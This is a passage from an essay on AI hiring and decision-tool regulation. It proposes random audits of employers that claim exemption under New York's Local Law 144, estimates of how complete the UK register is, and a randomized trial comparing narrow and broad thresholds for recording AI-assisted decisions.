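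A narrow threshold also replaces some auditing with analysis of whether the rule applies. A company that wants to stay outside Local Law 144 has to work out how its managers weigh each score, and DLA Piper advises companies to do this with a lawyer for every tool. A rule covering any tool that scores applicants would require more audits but much less of this analysis. It would also be easier for a department without AI expertise to enforce.

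### Testing the exemptions

Supporters of narrow thresholds believe that organizations mostly classify themselves honestly and that broader rules would make useful records hard to find among trivial ones. Critics believe that organizations escape narrow rules by describing influential tools as minor. A regulator could test how honestly organizations classify themselves by auditing a random sample of those that say they are exempt.

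Suppose 5,000 employers advertise jobs in New York City and publish no audit. The department picks 200 at random and asks each which software handled its applications, what the output was and how managers used it. It then watches a demonstration and checks the answers against the event logs for a few vacancies. If 30 of the 200 are covered, about 15% of the 5,000, or roughly 500 to 1,000 employers, are probably in breach. If none are covered, the true share is probably below 1.5%, which would be strong evidence for trusting employers.

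The department has already agreed to use interviews and demonstrations, so it would mainly need to apply them to employers that nobody has complained about. It would still have trouble with borderline cases, because the logs can't show how much weight a manager gave a score, but it could report those cases separately. If most of the sample were borderline, the threshold would be too vague to enforce.

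Public registers are easier to test. Researchers could compile their own list of in-scope tools from contracts, job advertisements and information requests, then check how many are on the register. If they found 50 such tools in the UK and 30 had records, the register would cover about 60% of in-scope tools, and its 136 records would imply a total of about 227. This assumes that the two lists are independent, but well-known tools are more likely to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher.

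Neither test would show whether a broader threshold leads to better decisions. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar organizations under different rules. They could start in January 2027, when Colorado's act and California's privacy rules begin to apply with different thresholds. If a national employer uses the same hiring software in Denver, Los Angeles and New York, researchers could compare how many applicants in each city learn that software scored them, how many ask for a review, and how often the employer changes its decision.

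The comparison would be rough, because the laws also differ in their penalties and in what they require employers to tell applicants. A large housing authority could run a more reliable one by randomly assigning each of its offices to one of two rules. Half would record decisions only when AI replaced the caseworker's judgment, and the other half would do so whenever AI summarized, ranked, scored or recommended. After a year, independent reviewers who didn't know which rule each office had followed would re-examine a random sample of decisions from every office and count the serious mistakes that staff had failed to correct. They would also compare the hours spent on records and check a sample of entries against the files.

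Every office would have to keep full event logs during the trial, whichever rule it followed. Otherwise, the offices with the narrow threshold might appear to make fewer mistakes because they had saved less evidence of them.
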